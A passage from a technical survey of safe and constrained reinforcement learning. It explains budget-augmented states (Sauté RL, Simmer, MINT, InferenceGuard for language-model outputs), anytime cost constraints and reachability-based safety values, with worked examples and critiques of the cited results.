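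Here the almost-sure limit is unattainable even with a perfect model. Without a model, the learner also struggles to verify a limit that is attainable. It can estimate expected harm by averaging over runs, and the estimate improves with more runs. To verify an almost-sure limit, it has to distinguish a harm probability of zero from a small one. After 1,000 harmless runs, a harm probability of 0.001 per run is still plausible, because it would produce that result 37% of the time.

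High-probability limits are difficult for a different reason. In their work on learning without restarts, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that a learner can estimate its chance of staying safe but has no straightforward way to adjust its policy to increase that chance. They therefore use the average constraint described earlier and leave guarantees of safety during training to future work.

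A guarantee from data can involve two probabilities. One is part of the limit itself, such as the share of runs that must stay within budget. The other is the chance that unrepresentative data led the learner to a wrong conclusion. For example, an algorithm may find a policy that meets an almost-sure limit, but only with 99% confidence. In the remaining 1% of cases, the policy it returns may exceed the limit.

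### Learning from damage

Model-free learning can still keep the number of violations small. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) write in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* that unsafe events during training are unavoidable with their model-free approach, and they aim to limit these events. In their simplest problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among several machines, some of which cause damage with an unknown probability. The learner drops a machine the first time it causes damage.

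A machine that causes damage half the time lasts 2 tries on average, and one that causes damage 1% of the time lasts 100. But the learner drops each harmful machine the first time it causes damage, so four of them cause at most four units of damage, however long the learner continues. The learner never drops a safe machine, because a safe machine never causes damage.

A limit that tolerates a small risk is harder to learn than one that tolerates none. If machines with a damage probability of up to 0.1 are acceptable, a single damage event doesn't show that a machine is unacceptable, so the learner needs a statistical test. Suppose the learner accepts at most a 5% chance of dropping a machine whose damage probability is 0.05 or less. By the paper's bound, the learner may then need about 146 tries on average to drop an unacceptable machine.

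In a Markov decision process, the damage may come several steps after the mistake, as when the car coasts for too long and hits the wall later. The learner therefore marks an action as unsafe if it causes damage directly or can lead to a state where every action is already marked unsafe. With 100 states, 4 actions, a damage delay of at most 3 steps and every possible transition having a probability of at least 1%, their bound on the expected number of samples is just under a million. They admit the bound is loose, and it also assumes that the learner can test any action in any state on demand, which is more practical in a simulator than in a real car.

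When the limit allows some damage, the same group adds the remaining budget to the state. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, treat damage as a signal that is 0 or 1 at each step and calculate the smallest budget m(x, u) with which action u is safe in state x:

m(x, u) = max over possible x' of {d(x, u, x') + min over u' of m(x', u')}.

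Here d is 1 if the transition can cause damage and 0 otherwise. The maximum covers every next state with a probability above zero. If a fall in a corridor causes 1 unit of damage and climbing out causes another, the robot needs a budget of 2 before it enters, whether the chance of a fall is 1% or 50%.

This is a backward computation of the feasible set, and it requires only a list of the possible transitions, without their probabilities. A learner that can sample every action in every state can build this list. If no possible transition has a probability below μ, the list is complete with probability at least 1 − δ after

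N ≥ (1/μ) ln(2S²A/δ)

samples of each state and action, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. With S = 100, A = 4, μ = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, this is 1,590 samples each, or 636,000 in total.

The number μ is prior knowledge, and the result depends heavily on it. If the robot can also fall with probability 0.001, 1,590 samples include no fall about 20% of the time. The calculated budget would then be too small, and the policy could exceed its limit while appearing safe.

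Castellano and colleagues use a one-state example to compare this kind of limit with a cap on expected damage. Going left earns a reward of 1 and causes 1 unit of damage, and going right ends the run. With a budget of 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right. A policy that can't observe the budget has to go right at once, because if it had any chance of going left, it could exceed the limit in some run.

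Under a cap of 5 on expected damage, their policy goes left with probability 5/6 every time. It earns 5 on average, the same as the policy with a budget, but damage exceeds 5 in about a third of runs and 20 in about 2%. The policy with a budget would also meet the expected cap, but the cap gives a learner no reason to prefer it.

### Too many possible totals

Once harm can take values other than 0 and 1, computation also becomes a problem. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2024) studies cost limits that must hold almost surely at every step. It allows negative costs, such as refuelling, so a limit on only the final total could miss an earlier violation. It adds the total cost so far to the state. When the starting budget is fixed, this total carries the same information as the remaining budget.

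Their method builds the augmented states forwards from the starting state and a total of zero. It adds each pair of state and total that the system could reach using actions certain to keep the next total within the budget, which leaves out totals that can't occur. Some of the remaining pairs may be dead ends, so an ordinary planning algorithm then computes the best actions from each pair and whether the limit can be met at all.

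The number of pairs can still be very large. Suppose a run has 20 steps, and at each step the controller can either incur a cost or avoid it. If every cost is 1, there are only 21 possible totals. If the costs double at each step, from 1 to 524,288, every combination of choices gives a different total, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible totals. A budget of 600,000 removes fewer than half of them, and with 40 steps of doubling costs there would be about a trillion.

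McMahan and Zhu prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows polynomially with its size. Their proof uses the knapsack problem, in which someone must pack the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. Each step offers one item, whose value is the reward and whose weight is the cost. The problem is therefore NP-hard even with one physical state, two actions, no randomness and a fully known model. With two or more limits, even finding a policy that meets them is NP-hard.

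Random policies don't help here, although they close the duality gap for a CMDP. For any random policy that meets the limit, McMahan and Zhu construct a deterministic one that also meets it and earns at least as much reward.

In practice, rounding often solves the problem. If all the costs are whole numbers from 0 to 10, a 20-step run has at most 201 possible totals. The method rounds other costs down to multiples of some unit. In the example with 2²⁰ totals and a budget of 600,000, a unit of 300 leaves at most 2,001 totals to track. Each of the 20 costs loses less than 300, so the true total can exceed the budget, but by less than 6,000, or 1%. The nine smallest costs, from 1 to 256, round to zero.

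The resulting policy gets at least as much reward as the best policy within the true budget, because rounding down only makes more choices available. To avoid exceeding the budget, the designer can run the same calculation with a budget of 594,000. The policy then stays within 600,000, but its reward is only guaranteed to be at least the best possible for 594,000. That can be much lower than the best for 600,000, since the best reward may jump when the budget crosses a threshold, as at the robot's junction.

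In tests on randomly generated knapsack problems, the exact method took about a minute for 15 steps, and the approximation took 2 seconds for 100 steps. The overspending and strict versions earned similar rewards even in the worst trials. Random problems tend to be easier than the worst case, so these results don't contradict the proof.

A learner can solve the augmented problem without knowing the transition probabilities, but McMahan and Zhu's bound on the number of samples it needs grows in proportion to the number of possible totals, because they apply a general algorithm to the augmented states. They list avoiding all violations during learning as an open question.

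### Violations that grow with the square root of time

Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, avoid this growth by estimating only the physical transitions. The learner already knows how each action changes the budget, so it can use one observed transition at every budget level, as in the example of the fast road. They study a task that never ends, with a limit on average harm per step.

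Let e be the total harm so far minus the total that the average allows, so e = −z for a budget that starts at zero. It can rise or fall by at most 1 per step. The method charges a penalty

Φ(e) = 0 for e ≤ 0, Λe²/(2W) for 0 < e ≤ W, and Λ(e − W/2) for e > W.

At each step, the learner's penalty is only the change in Φ, so the penalties over the whole run add up to Φ at the final e. Each further unit of excess harm adds a penalty of about Λe/W, capped at Λ per unit. With Λ = 4 and W = 100, a further unit adds about 1 when e is 25, and 4 when e is 100 or more.

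Lagrangian methods also raise the penalty after a violation, but each change to the penalty alters the reward the learner is trying to maximize. Here the reward stays a fixed function of the augmented state, which makes the learning easier to analyse. The analysis requires the reward at each step to be bounded, so it does not allow the infinite penalty that Sootla and colleagues use for limits that must hold almost surely. With a bounded penalty, the learner will sometimes violate the constraint to gain information or reward.

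The main theorem shows that, with high probability, regret and total violation are both at most of order √T after T steps, apart from logarithmic factors. Regret is the reward lost compared with the best policy that meets the limit, and total violation is the final value of e. The average violation per step shrinks towards zero, but the bound on the total keeps growing, so a run that is 100 times as long can have about 10 times as much total violation. The theorem therefore allows some violations during learning and puts no fixed cap on the harm done in an endless run.

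The bound also contains a factor of S²A, which is 400 with 10 states and 4 actions. Since the violation can't exceed T, the bound is uninformative until 400√T is smaller than T. That takes more than 160,000 steps, even ignoring the bound's other factors.

Steps below the allowance also cancel out violations. A machine that exceeds its allowance by 1 unit in each of 500 steps and stays 1 unit below it in each of the next 500 has a total violation of zero.

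The theorem assumes considerable prior knowledge, leaving only the transition probabilities unknown. The states and actions are finite, and the learner knows the reward and the harm of every action in every state. Some policy must keep harm below the limit by a margin whose size the learner knows. The learner also needs two numbers that measure how much the starting state can matter under the best policy.

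The theorem also requires the system to be weakly communicating, which rules out permanent traps that a better policy could have avoided. A system in which a robot wrecks itself in one room but could have stayed in another doesn't satisfy this condition. The theorem therefore doesn't cover irreversible mistakes like those in the two-worlds argument.

Yu and colleagues tested the algorithm for 32,000 steps on a small problem in which the most rewarding policy breaks the limit. Averaged over ten trials, regret and violation both grew more slowly than the number of steps. One earlier algorithm earned more than the best permitted policy, but its violation grew in proportion to the number of steps. The new algorithm's computing time grows as T^{5/2}, so a run with ten times as many steps takes about 316 times as long to compute.

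## Training a policy on the state and the remaining budget

Sauté RL, short for "safety augmented" reinforcement learning, trains a neural-network policy on both the state and the remaining budget. It changes the environment instead of the learning algorithm, so a designer can combine it with almost any algorithm that already works on the task.

### Wrapping the environment

In reinforcement learning software, the environment is a program that receives a control and returns the next state and the cost. Sauté RL adds a wrapper, a small program between the environment and the learner, which works as follows:

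- at the start of each run, it appends a budget variable z = 1 to the state
- after each step, it reads the safety cost l and subtracts l/d from z, where d is the total allowed (for a discounted limit, it then divides by the discount factor)
- if z is negative, it replaces the task cost with a fixed number n
- it passes the new state, including z, and the cost to the learner.

Dividing by d scales the new input, z, so that it is 1 when the budget is full and 0 when it is empty. In the pendulum tests below, a pole θ degrees from upright incurs a safety cost of 1 − |θ − 25|/50 per step if θ is between −25 and 75, and none otherwise. With d = 40, a step at 25 degrees lowers z by 0.025, and a step with the pole upright lowers it by 0.0125.

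Unlike a Lagrangian method, this approach needs no multiplier and no separate estimate of future safety costs. The task cost stays the same until the budget runs out, so the learner can get earlier warning only from the value function. As training goes on, the value function's estimated cost rises in states with little budget left, because runs from those states often exhaust the budget and incur the cost n.

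In Sootla and colleagues' formula, the penalty at each step depends on the budget before that step. If a run has a fixed last step, the policy could exceed its limit on that step without being penalized. The wrapper should therefore subtract the safety cost before checking the sign of z.

### What the theorems cover

Sootla and colleagues show that, for systems without randomness, the same policies are optimal for the constrained problem, its Lagrangian form, and the problem with an infinite cost once the budget is negative.

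Sootla and colleagues prove that the Bellman equation holds for random systems at every finite n. As n grows, the optimal value function rises towards that of the infinite-cost problem. They also prove that if an optimal policy for the infinite-cost problem has a finite expected cost, it is the best policy among those that keep z ≥ 0 almost surely.

The results for finite n require a bounded, nonnegative task cost, with a technical restriction on its jumps, and a closed and bounded set of controls. The transitions must also be weakly continuous, meaning that a small change in the state or control changes the distribution of next states only slightly. Normally distributed noise meets this condition if its mean and variance vary continuously.

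The continuity condition applies to the budget too. The pendulum's safety cost falls smoothly to zero at both ends of its range, so z changes smoothly with the angle. A safety cost of 1 per step inside a hazard zone and 0 outside makes the next value of z jump at the zone's edge, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover that case. The robot tests described below use this kind of cost.

### What a finite n leaves open

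A computer can't train with an infinite cost, so the designer has to choose a finite n. Sootla and colleagues used n = 200 for the double pendulum. With an illustrative discount factor of 0.99 and an endless run, the penalties after a violation add up to 200/(1 − 0.99) = 20,000. Taking a risk of violation below 1 in 20,000 is therefore worthwhile if it saves one unit of task cost.

Suppose a shortcut saves one unit but immediately exceeds the budget in 1 run out of 100,000. With n = 200, the expected penalty is 0.2, so the optimal policy takes the shortcut. With n = 2,000, the expected penalty is 2 and the optimal policy avoids it, but it would still take a shortcut with the same saving and a risk of one in a million. The convergence theorem doesn't give a sufficient value of n for a particular system. If the designer knows that every risky action causes an immediate violation at least 1%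 of the time, then n = 200 makes the expected penalty at least 200 units, which outweighs any smaller saving.

Later violations incur smaller penalties. Discounted to the start of the run, the penalty for exceeding the budget at step 500 is only 20,000 × 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 131. In a run of fixed length, the penalties also stop when the run ends, so a violation with ten steps left adds at most 2,000.

The penalty also does not depend on the size of the violation. Once z is negative, every step incurs the same penalty n whatever the policy does, so a policy that has exceeded its limit by 0.1 receives no larger penalty per step if it goes on to exceed it by 10. A designer who cares about the size of the excess can add a penalty that grows as z falls further below zero.

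### The pendulum tests

Sootla and colleagues trained each method with five random seeds and tested each resulting policy on 100 runs. They set the safety discount factor for Sauté RL to 1, so its budget counted actual accumulated cost.

In the swing-up task, a motor has to raise a hanging pole. The angles that use up the budget of 30 lie mostly on one side of upright, so the pole should come up on the other side. Sootla and colleagues wrapped three standard model-free algorithms: TRPO; proximal policy optimization (PPO), which also limits the size of each policy update; and soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses data from earlier policies. After 300 rounds of training, every test run of the wrapped algorithms stayed within the budget, while the Lagrangian versions and CPO exceeded it in some runs. SAC with the wrapper performed best overall.

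They also wrapped two methods that learn a model of the dynamics, MBPO and PETS. Both stayed within the budget but lost some task performance. The PETS results come from only 25 test runs per policy.

These results are weaker than the almost-sure limit the method aims for. A policy that exceeds its budget in 3% of runs still has about a 5% chance of completing 100 runs without a violation.

The double pendulum task is to balance two linked poles for up to 200 steps, with a budget of 40. Holding the first pole upright uses 0.5 of the budget per step, so the budget covers about 80 steps with that pole upright. A policy can score at most about 1 per step. Sauté policies had average scores between 72 and 84 in these tests, close to what 80 good steps would earn.

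Policies that behave very differently can meet the same cap on average cost. A policy could balance for all 200 steps in 40% of runs, at a cost of 100 each, and drop the pole at once in the rest. Its average cost would be 40 and its average score up to 80, about the same as for a policy that balances for 80 steps every time. CPO and Lagrangian TRPO behaved somewhat like the first policy, meeting the cap on average by favouring the task from some starting positions and safety from others. In some runs they behaved much like TRPO without a constraint. Sootla and colleagues tried other settings for Lagrangian TRPO but found none that did much better than the default.

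### Removing the budget input

Sootla and colleagues also trained policies with only one of the method's two changes. When they kept the budget input but left the task cost unchanged, the double pendulum policy behaved like unconstrained TRPO, as we would expect, since its objective did not penalize violations.

With the same penalty but without the budget input, the double pendulum policy scored much worse and left much of its budget unused. The policy has to leave the angles that use up the budget before it runs out. The same position may come with plenty of budget left in one run and almost none in another, and a policy that can't observe the budget can't distinguish the two. A heavy penalty then makes it act as if little were left.

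Removing the budget input did little harm on the swing-up. The test runs all started near the same hanging position, so they had used similar amounts of the budget at each point in the swing-up. The policy could therefore estimate the remaining budget well from the physical state. A designer who tests only from similar starts could easily conclude that the budget input is unnecessary.

### The effect of n on training

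The table shows the results for different values of n after 600 rounds of training, again on the double pendulum with a budget of 40.

| n | Average score | Average safety cost | Safety cost at the 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.9 | 37.6 | 39.7 |
| 10 | 71.7 | 38.4 | 39.5 |
| 100 | 79.3 | 37.7 | 39.7 |
| 1,000 | 84.0 | 38.2 | 39.4 |
| 10,000 | 79.0 | 38.1 | 39.5 |
| 100,000 | 76.4 | 37.9 | 39.5 |

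The policies kept at least 95% of runs within the limit at every n, even at n = 0. The task gives a reward at each step, so a cost of zero after a violation apparently means that the policy loses all further reward, which is already a penalty.

The choice of n therefore mainly affected the score and the few worst runs. The score peaked at n = 1,000 and then fell. One likely cause of the numerical problems at very large n is that the value network must represent task-cost differences of less than 1 alongside penalties of 100,000, so small relative errors in the penalty hide those differences.

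The designer can start with an n that clearly outweighs any possible task saving, raise it while violations persist, and stop when the score begins to fall. If rare violations remain at that point, a larger n is unlikely to remove them.

### Using one policy for several budgets

Because the budget is part of the starting state, a designer can change it after training. Sootla and colleagues trained double pendulum policies with a budget of 60 and tested them with budgets of 40 and 80. The policies performed similarly to ones trained for those budgets, although a few runs exceeded the limit.

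Another set of policies started each training run with a random budget between 5 and 100. These policies kept to the tested limits more reliably than the ones trained only at 60. A policy trained only at 60 never starts a run with 40 units and never has 80, whereas random starting budgets expose the learner to many combinations of position and budget.

### Reacher and Safety Gym

Reacher is a simulated two-joint arm that has to avoid an unsafe region. Safety Gym is a set of simulated robot tasks from OpenAI. Sootla and colleagues used a version in which a robot must reach a goal with a hazard zone nearby. They tested a simple "point" robot, whose policy receives 46 state variables, and a car, whose policy receives 56.

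Each cell in the table gives the average safety cost recorded during training, followed by the 99th percentile. The PID Lagrangian method adjusts the multiplier with a PID controller, and the CVaR method constrains the average cost of the worst runs.

| Method | Reacher, limit 10 | Point robot, limit 20 | Car, limit 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, no constraint | 18.2, 19.4 | 16.2, 55.1 | 19.9, 68.0 |
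| CPO | 10.0, 13.2 | 17.9, 58.0 | 16.8, 73.0 |
| Lagrangian TRPO | 6.4, 14.9 | 19.2, 55.1 | 16.7, 64.1 |
| PID Lagrangian | 5.7, 10.9 | 18.2, 59.8 | 13.7, 83.0 |
| CVaR Lagrangian | 7.8, 17.4 | 0.9, 33.0 | 1.0, 39.0 |
| Sauté TRPO | 4.5, 9.1 | 0.2, 0 | 0.2, 0 |

On Reacher, Sauté TRPO was the only method whose 99th percentile was within the limit, and its task score was less than 1% below that of unconstrained TRPO. But none of the Lagrangian methods had converged on this task, so part of the difference may come from unfinished training.

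In Safety Gym, the comparison mainly shows the difference between limiting the average cost and limiting the cost of each run. Sootla and colleagues set the budget to roughly the average cost of unconstrained TRPO, so methods that constrain only the average needed to change the policy little. Lagrangian TRPO's average cost of 19.2 on the point robot satisfies its constraint, even though many runs had costs above 50.

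Sauté TRPO almost always kept both robots out of the hazard zone. At most 1% of its runs had any safety cost. For the car, the average cost across all runs was 0.22, so the runs with any cost must have averaged at least 22, and some must have exceeded the limit of 20. Tests of the saved policies also produced a few violations.

Since the policies rarely used any of the budget, the test shows little about how well they would use it. Sauté TRPO's average task scores were slightly lower than Lagrangian TRPO's, at 2.77 against 2.96 for the point robot and 2.81 against 2.91 for the car. Most runs scored about the same under both methods, but Sauté TRPO's average was lowered by a few runs in which it seemed to put safety ahead of the task.

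Replacing task costs with a penalty creates a difficulty in Safety Gym because it changes the scale of the costs, which are designed to be close to zero at each step and so suit TRPO and PPO. Sootla and colleagues tuned the training settings for Sauté TRPO in Safety Gym but left CPO and Lagrangian TRPO at their defaults, which may have favoured their own method.

### Raising the budget during training

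Sauté RL aims for a safe final policy but does not address violations during training. In a follow-up, *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) introduce Simmer, which starts training with a small budget and raises it towards the real limit. They had observed that smaller budgets usually caused smaller bursts of safety cost during training. If the real limit is 30 and training starts with a budget of 10, a policy can exceed that budget by 15 and still stay within the real limit.

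The designer picks a sequence of budgets, and the task must be solvable at each of them. PI Simmer, one version of Simmer, adjusts the training budget with a proportional–integral controller, which responds to the latest error and the sum of recent errors. The error is the scheduled budget minus the highest cost of any run in the latest round. Suppose the scheduled budget is 20 and the highest cost is 26, so the error is −6, and the recent errors, including this one, add up to −10. With the gains used in the tests, 0.01 and 0.005, the training budget changes by 0.01 × (−6) + 0.005 × (−10) = −0.11.

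The other version, Q Simmer, uses Q-learning to decide whether to lower, keep or raise the budget after each round. If the latest cost was well above the budget, lowering the budget earns a reward of 2 and the other choices earn −1. If the cost was well below, raising the budget earns the most. This version doesn't need a schedule for changing the budget.

On the swing-up task, both versions reduced the number of training runs that exceeded the limit, and PI Simmer did better. Neither removed the burst of violations at the start. Sootla and colleagues consider this burst unavoidable for their model-free approach without further assumptions about the environment. Their view is consistent with the argument that a learner with no prior knowledge can't identify a dangerous action without trying it.

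Simmer was also tested with a simple schedule on six standard Safety Gym tasks with a cap on average cost. The schedule raised the budget from 10 to 25 in steps of 5. Compared with PID Lagrangian at a constant cap of 25, Simmer reduced the average safety cost per training step by between 22% and 30%. The schedule itself can explain most of this reduction. If the four budget levels last equally long, their average is 17.5, which is 30% below 25.

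By the end of training, the two methods had similar safety costs. Simmer's returns were lower on four tasks and higher on two. Its largest shortfall was on a task where a car drives to a goal, where its return was 24.0 and the other method's was 27.5. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that Simmer needs more data because it effectively learns a series of policies.

When the limit applies only to the average cost, the best random policy can do without the budget input, as the junction example showed. But the input can still make training easier. In their swing-up tests, Lagrangian PPO with the budget input kept its average cost within the cap almost throughout training, while the version without it had trouble converging under the same settings. The input gives the policy an updated measure of the remaining allowance at every step, whereas without it the training signal reflects an excess only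 after the run. Better tuning might also have helped the plain version.

### Interventions with known costs

A controller can enforce a budget without a penalty if the amount each action uses is known in advance. In *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints*, Mguni, Yang and colleagues study limits on interventions such as insulin doses or emergency stock orders. Their method, MINT, adds the remaining budget for each resource to the state and blocks every action that would use more of any resource than remains. Doing nothing is always possible and uses no resources. The budgets therefore never become negative, even during training or with a badly trained policy.

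This guarantee would fail for a robot that receives radiation while standing still, because the robot has no action that leaves its budget unchanged. The guarantee also covers only the resource. A patient can stay within an insulin budget and still develop dangerously low blood sugar, so Mguni and colleagues add a separate check that simulates the next few steps and rejects a dose if it predicts an unsafe state.

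The state also includes the remaining effect of earlier interventions. If a long-acting dose loses 10% of its effect per step, a 10-unit dose has the effect of 9 units after one step and 8.1 after two. A policy that observed only the current blood sugar could give another dose before the first had finished working. The budget wouldn't prevent this, because it records how much insulin the policy has used but not when.

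MINT first proposes amounts for two interventions, one short-acting and one long-acting, then carries out one of them or neither. In a simulator of type 1 diabetes, it kept blood sugar in the target range 90.9% of the time, and blood sugar never fell below the range. A single policy over all actions, with the same extra state variables, kept it in range 64.7% of the time.

Both policies observed the budgets, so the gain must come mainly from choosing the amount separately from the intervention. MINT outperformed the single policy at every budget tight enough to restrict the policy, but had no advantage when there was no limit. The tests also included simulated locomotion and inventory management, and MINT had the best average result on two of the three kinds of task.

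### A safety budget for generated text

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a control problem. The state is the prompt and the text so far, the control is the next token, and a second neural network, the cost model, scores how harmful the text is. The method, InferenceGuard, subtracts these scores from a budget of 10 as the language model writes, without retraining it.

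In the main tests, the program samples 128 continuations of 32 tokens each. It gives a large penalty to any that have used up the budget, keeps the best quarter and extends them to at most 128 tokens. If none of the continuations is acceptable, it samples once more, avoiding at each position the tokens that the failed continuations had there. If the second attempt also fails, it continues with what it has.

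One version adds a critic, a network with about 0.7 billion parameters that predicts whether the finished response will stay within the budget and how useful it will be. The critic learns from five sampled responses to each training prompt. It takes the remaining budget and the language model's internal activations as inputs. Using the activations makes it smaller and faster than a network that reads the text.

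Ji and colleagues also tried adding the budget to methods that choose one token at a time without looking ahead, and found it ineffective. The budget didn't affect these methods' choices until it ran out, and by then they couldn't recover. Sauté RL avoids this problem because its value function learns to anticipate the penalty.

The table gives the share of responses within the budget, followed by the average helpfulness score from a separate reward model. Alpaca-7B had no safety training, while Beaver-7B did. Beam search is similar to InferenceGuard but lacks its second attempt and critic.

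| Method | Alpaca-7B | Beaver-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 29.5%, 6.2 | 75.9%, 5.8 |
| Beam search with a fixed price on harm | 52.4%, 6.7 | 87.4%, 8.6 |
| Beam search with a budget | 61.8%, 8.7 | 97.4%, 10.3 |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 91.0%, 6.8 | 100%, 10.3 |

With the same type of search, replacing the penalty with a budget improved both safety and helpfulness. InferenceGuard made Alpaca much safer but less helpful than beam search with a budget did. It also took about 71 seconds per response, compared with 1.1 seconds for the language model alone.

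The paper's guarantee has the same form as the one for Sauté RL. If an optimal policy for the infinite-cost problem has a finite cost, it stays within the budget almost surely. A further theorem extends this guarantee from the language model's internal state to the text, assuming the internal state contains everything needed to determine the costs and transitions. But the search examines only a limited number of samples, so it may not find the optimal policy. On Alpaca, the search exceeded the budget in 9% of responses.

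The 100% safety rate on Beaver also depends on the cost model, which both steers the search and scores the final responses. If the cost model assigns a low cost to a harmful answer, the search can select that answer and the test will count it as safe. Searching through many candidates makes this more likely, because the search keeps those with low costs, including any that were scored wrongly. The safety rate therefore measures how well the method satisfies the cost model. Checking whether the responses are safe would require human reviewers or an independent cost model.

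The guarantee also assumes that costs are never negative, yet the average cost reported for Beaver was −2.94. If the program adds negative scores to the total without first setting them to zero, a harmless passage can increase the remaining budget and allow a harmful one later. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) to future work.

### Practical faults

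The recorded budget is only as accurate as the measurements of harm. If harm can reach 0.5 per step and each measurement arrives three steps late, the recorded budget may be up to 1.5 units too high. The designer can hold back that amount from the budget, or add the recent controls to the state so that the policy can estimate the harm not yet recorded. If harm can only be scored at the end of a run, z stays at its starting value until it is too late to act, so the policy needs a prediction of the final harm, such as the one InferenceGuard's critic provides.

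Undetected harm is worse because no later measurement corrects it. If a sensor detects only 80% of the harm, a robot with a budget of 10 can cause 12.5 units of harm without z going negative. Small constant errors also add up. A reading that is 0.01 too low at every step misses 2 units over 200 steps. More training won't fix this, because the penalty depends on the same faulty measurement.

Dividing the remaining budget by the limit d can make important differences very small, even when the measurements are correct. If d is 1,000 units and the best control changes only when fewer than 5 remain, the normalized input differs by just 0.005 between 5 units and none. A neural network may learn this distinction slowly or miss it. A second input that magnifies low values can help. If d is zero, the division is impossible, so the wrapper has to check directly for any harm.

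If the budget changes after training, z must stay on the original scale. For a policy trained with a budget of 60, a new budget of 40 should start at z = 40/60 ≈ 0.67, and the wrapper should still divide each cost by 60. If the designer instead starts z at 1 and divides by 40, z = 0.5 means 20 units are left, but in training it meant 30.

Some runs start with too little budget for any policy to avoid a violation. Suppose a robot needs at least 6 units of budget to leave a radioactive room, and training draws its starting budget uniformly between 5 and 100. About 1% of runs then start with too little. Every policy eventually incurs the penalty in these runs, and because the penalty is the same for small and large violations, the robot doesn't learn to minimize the harm. With discounting, it may even learn to postpone the violation when doing so increases the total harm. Sootla and colleagues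 fixed the hazard's position, which is usually random, in their Safety Gym tests to keep unsolvable problems out of the results.

They also leave problems with several limits to future work and note that the penalty then becomes harder to design. If the wrapper applies a penalty of n whenever at least one budget is negative, a robot that has exceeded its fuel limit gets no extra penalty for exceeding its radiation limit too. A separate penalty for each budget restores the incentive to stay within the remaining limits, but the designer then has to decide how serious each violation is relative to the others. The training data must also include runs in which several budgets are low at once. A policy trained only on runs in which either fuel or radiation allowance was low may do badly when both are nearly gone.

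## Learning which states are safe before optimising the task

Sauté RL trains a policy on both safety and the task through a single cost signal. The classical theory separates the two by first computing the feasible set and then searching for the best controls that stay inside it. A learner without a model can follow the same two steps if it estimates the set from data. Since the estimate doesn't depend on the task, the learner can reuse it when the reward changes.

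### The worst violation still to come

The safety value for a path constraint is the one from the section on feasibility with its sign reversed. Let g = −h be the amount by which a state violates the constraint, with negative values for the remaining margin. Then V(x) is the smallest worst violation that any policy can achieve from x onwards:

V(x) = min over policies of max over t of g(xₜ).

If V(x) ≤ 0, some policy starting from x can satisfy the constraint forever. For the braking car at distance y from the wall, g = −y and V = v²/2 − y.

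The worst violation is either the present one or a later one, so

V(x) = max{g(x), minᵤ V(x')}.

A learner can apply this rule to recorded transitions, much as Q-learning applies the ordinary Bellman equation. The learner must observe g and the next state, but does not need a formula for the dynamics.

The equation also has wrong solutions that learning never corrects. Suppose the car has stopped for good 1 m from the wall, so g = −1 and x' = x. The equation becomes V = max(−1, V), which holds for every V ≥ −1. If the learner's first estimate is 5, each update returns 5, and the learner treats a safe state as unsafe forever.

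Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, solved this problem by adding a discount. *λ-Reachability* (2026), which applies the idea to humanoid robots, writes the equation for a fixed policy as

V(x) = (1 − γ)g(x) + γ max{g(x), V(x')}.

With γ = 0.9, the stopped car's estimate goes from 5 to 4.4, then to 3.86, and falls below zero after 18 updates. Updating every state multiplies the distance between any two estimates by at most γ. This makes the update a contraction, so it has exactly one solution, and repeated updates converge to it from any starting estimate. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) proves this for a version that also allows for the worst disturbance. A survey, *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), describes another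 discounted formula that converges faster.

These proofs assume the learner stores a separate value for each state. Updating a neural network's estimate for one state also changes its estimates for many others, so the proofs no longer guarantee convergence.

### How the discount distorts the safe set

The discounted equation has a slightly different solution from the original. Suppose a crash is unavoidable and k steps away, with g = −1 until then and g = 1 afterwards. The discounted value is 2γᵏ − 1. With γ = 0.9, the value is 0.06 six steps before the crash and −0.04 seven steps before it, so a car that is certain to crash in seven steps counts as safe. With γ = 0.99, the same mistake occurs only when the crash is at least 69 steps away. *λ-Reachability* interprets γ as the probability that the episode continues. This helps explain the error, because a distant crash counts for less if the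 episode may end first.

As γ approaches 1, the solution approaches the true safety value, but learning slows down. The stopped car's estimate takes 179 updates to fall below zero with γ = 0.99, compared with 18 for γ = 0.9.

For a system that must also reach a target, discounting makes the learned set conservative. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that at any γ, the set contains only states from which the system can reach the target safely. However, it can leave out some of those states. If the value is 1 outside the target and −1 inside it, for example, a target more than six steps away counts as out of reach when γ = 0.9. A designer using a discount should therefore check whether the system must reach a target or only stay safe, because the same γ can make the learned set too small in the first case and too large in the second.

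### Adding the task

Fisac and colleagues' safety value determines which states are safe, but not how to perform a task in them. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* adds the task by maximizing reward subject to V^π(x) ≤ 0, where V^π is the worst future violation under the policy π being trained. It imposes this constraint only in states where some policy can satisfy it. In other states a violation is unavoidable, so the policy should minimize it.

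The largest violation is a poor measure of harm when some violation is unavoidable. Suppose a robot can violate its constraint either by 3 for one step or by 2 for 50 steps. Minimizing the maximum violation leads to choosing the second option. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead minimizes the discounted sum of violations outside the feasible set, which favors the first option unless the discount is very heavy. Under some assumptions, the resulting policy also returns to the feasible set whenever possible.

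### Feasibility during training

The feasible set contains the states from which some policy is safe, but a learner has to run its current policy. Yang and colleagues developed their feasibility theory partly for policies still in training. They distinguish the real constraint from the one the designer imposes during training. For the car, the real constraint is never to pass the wall, and the training constraint could be v² ≤ 2y at the next step.

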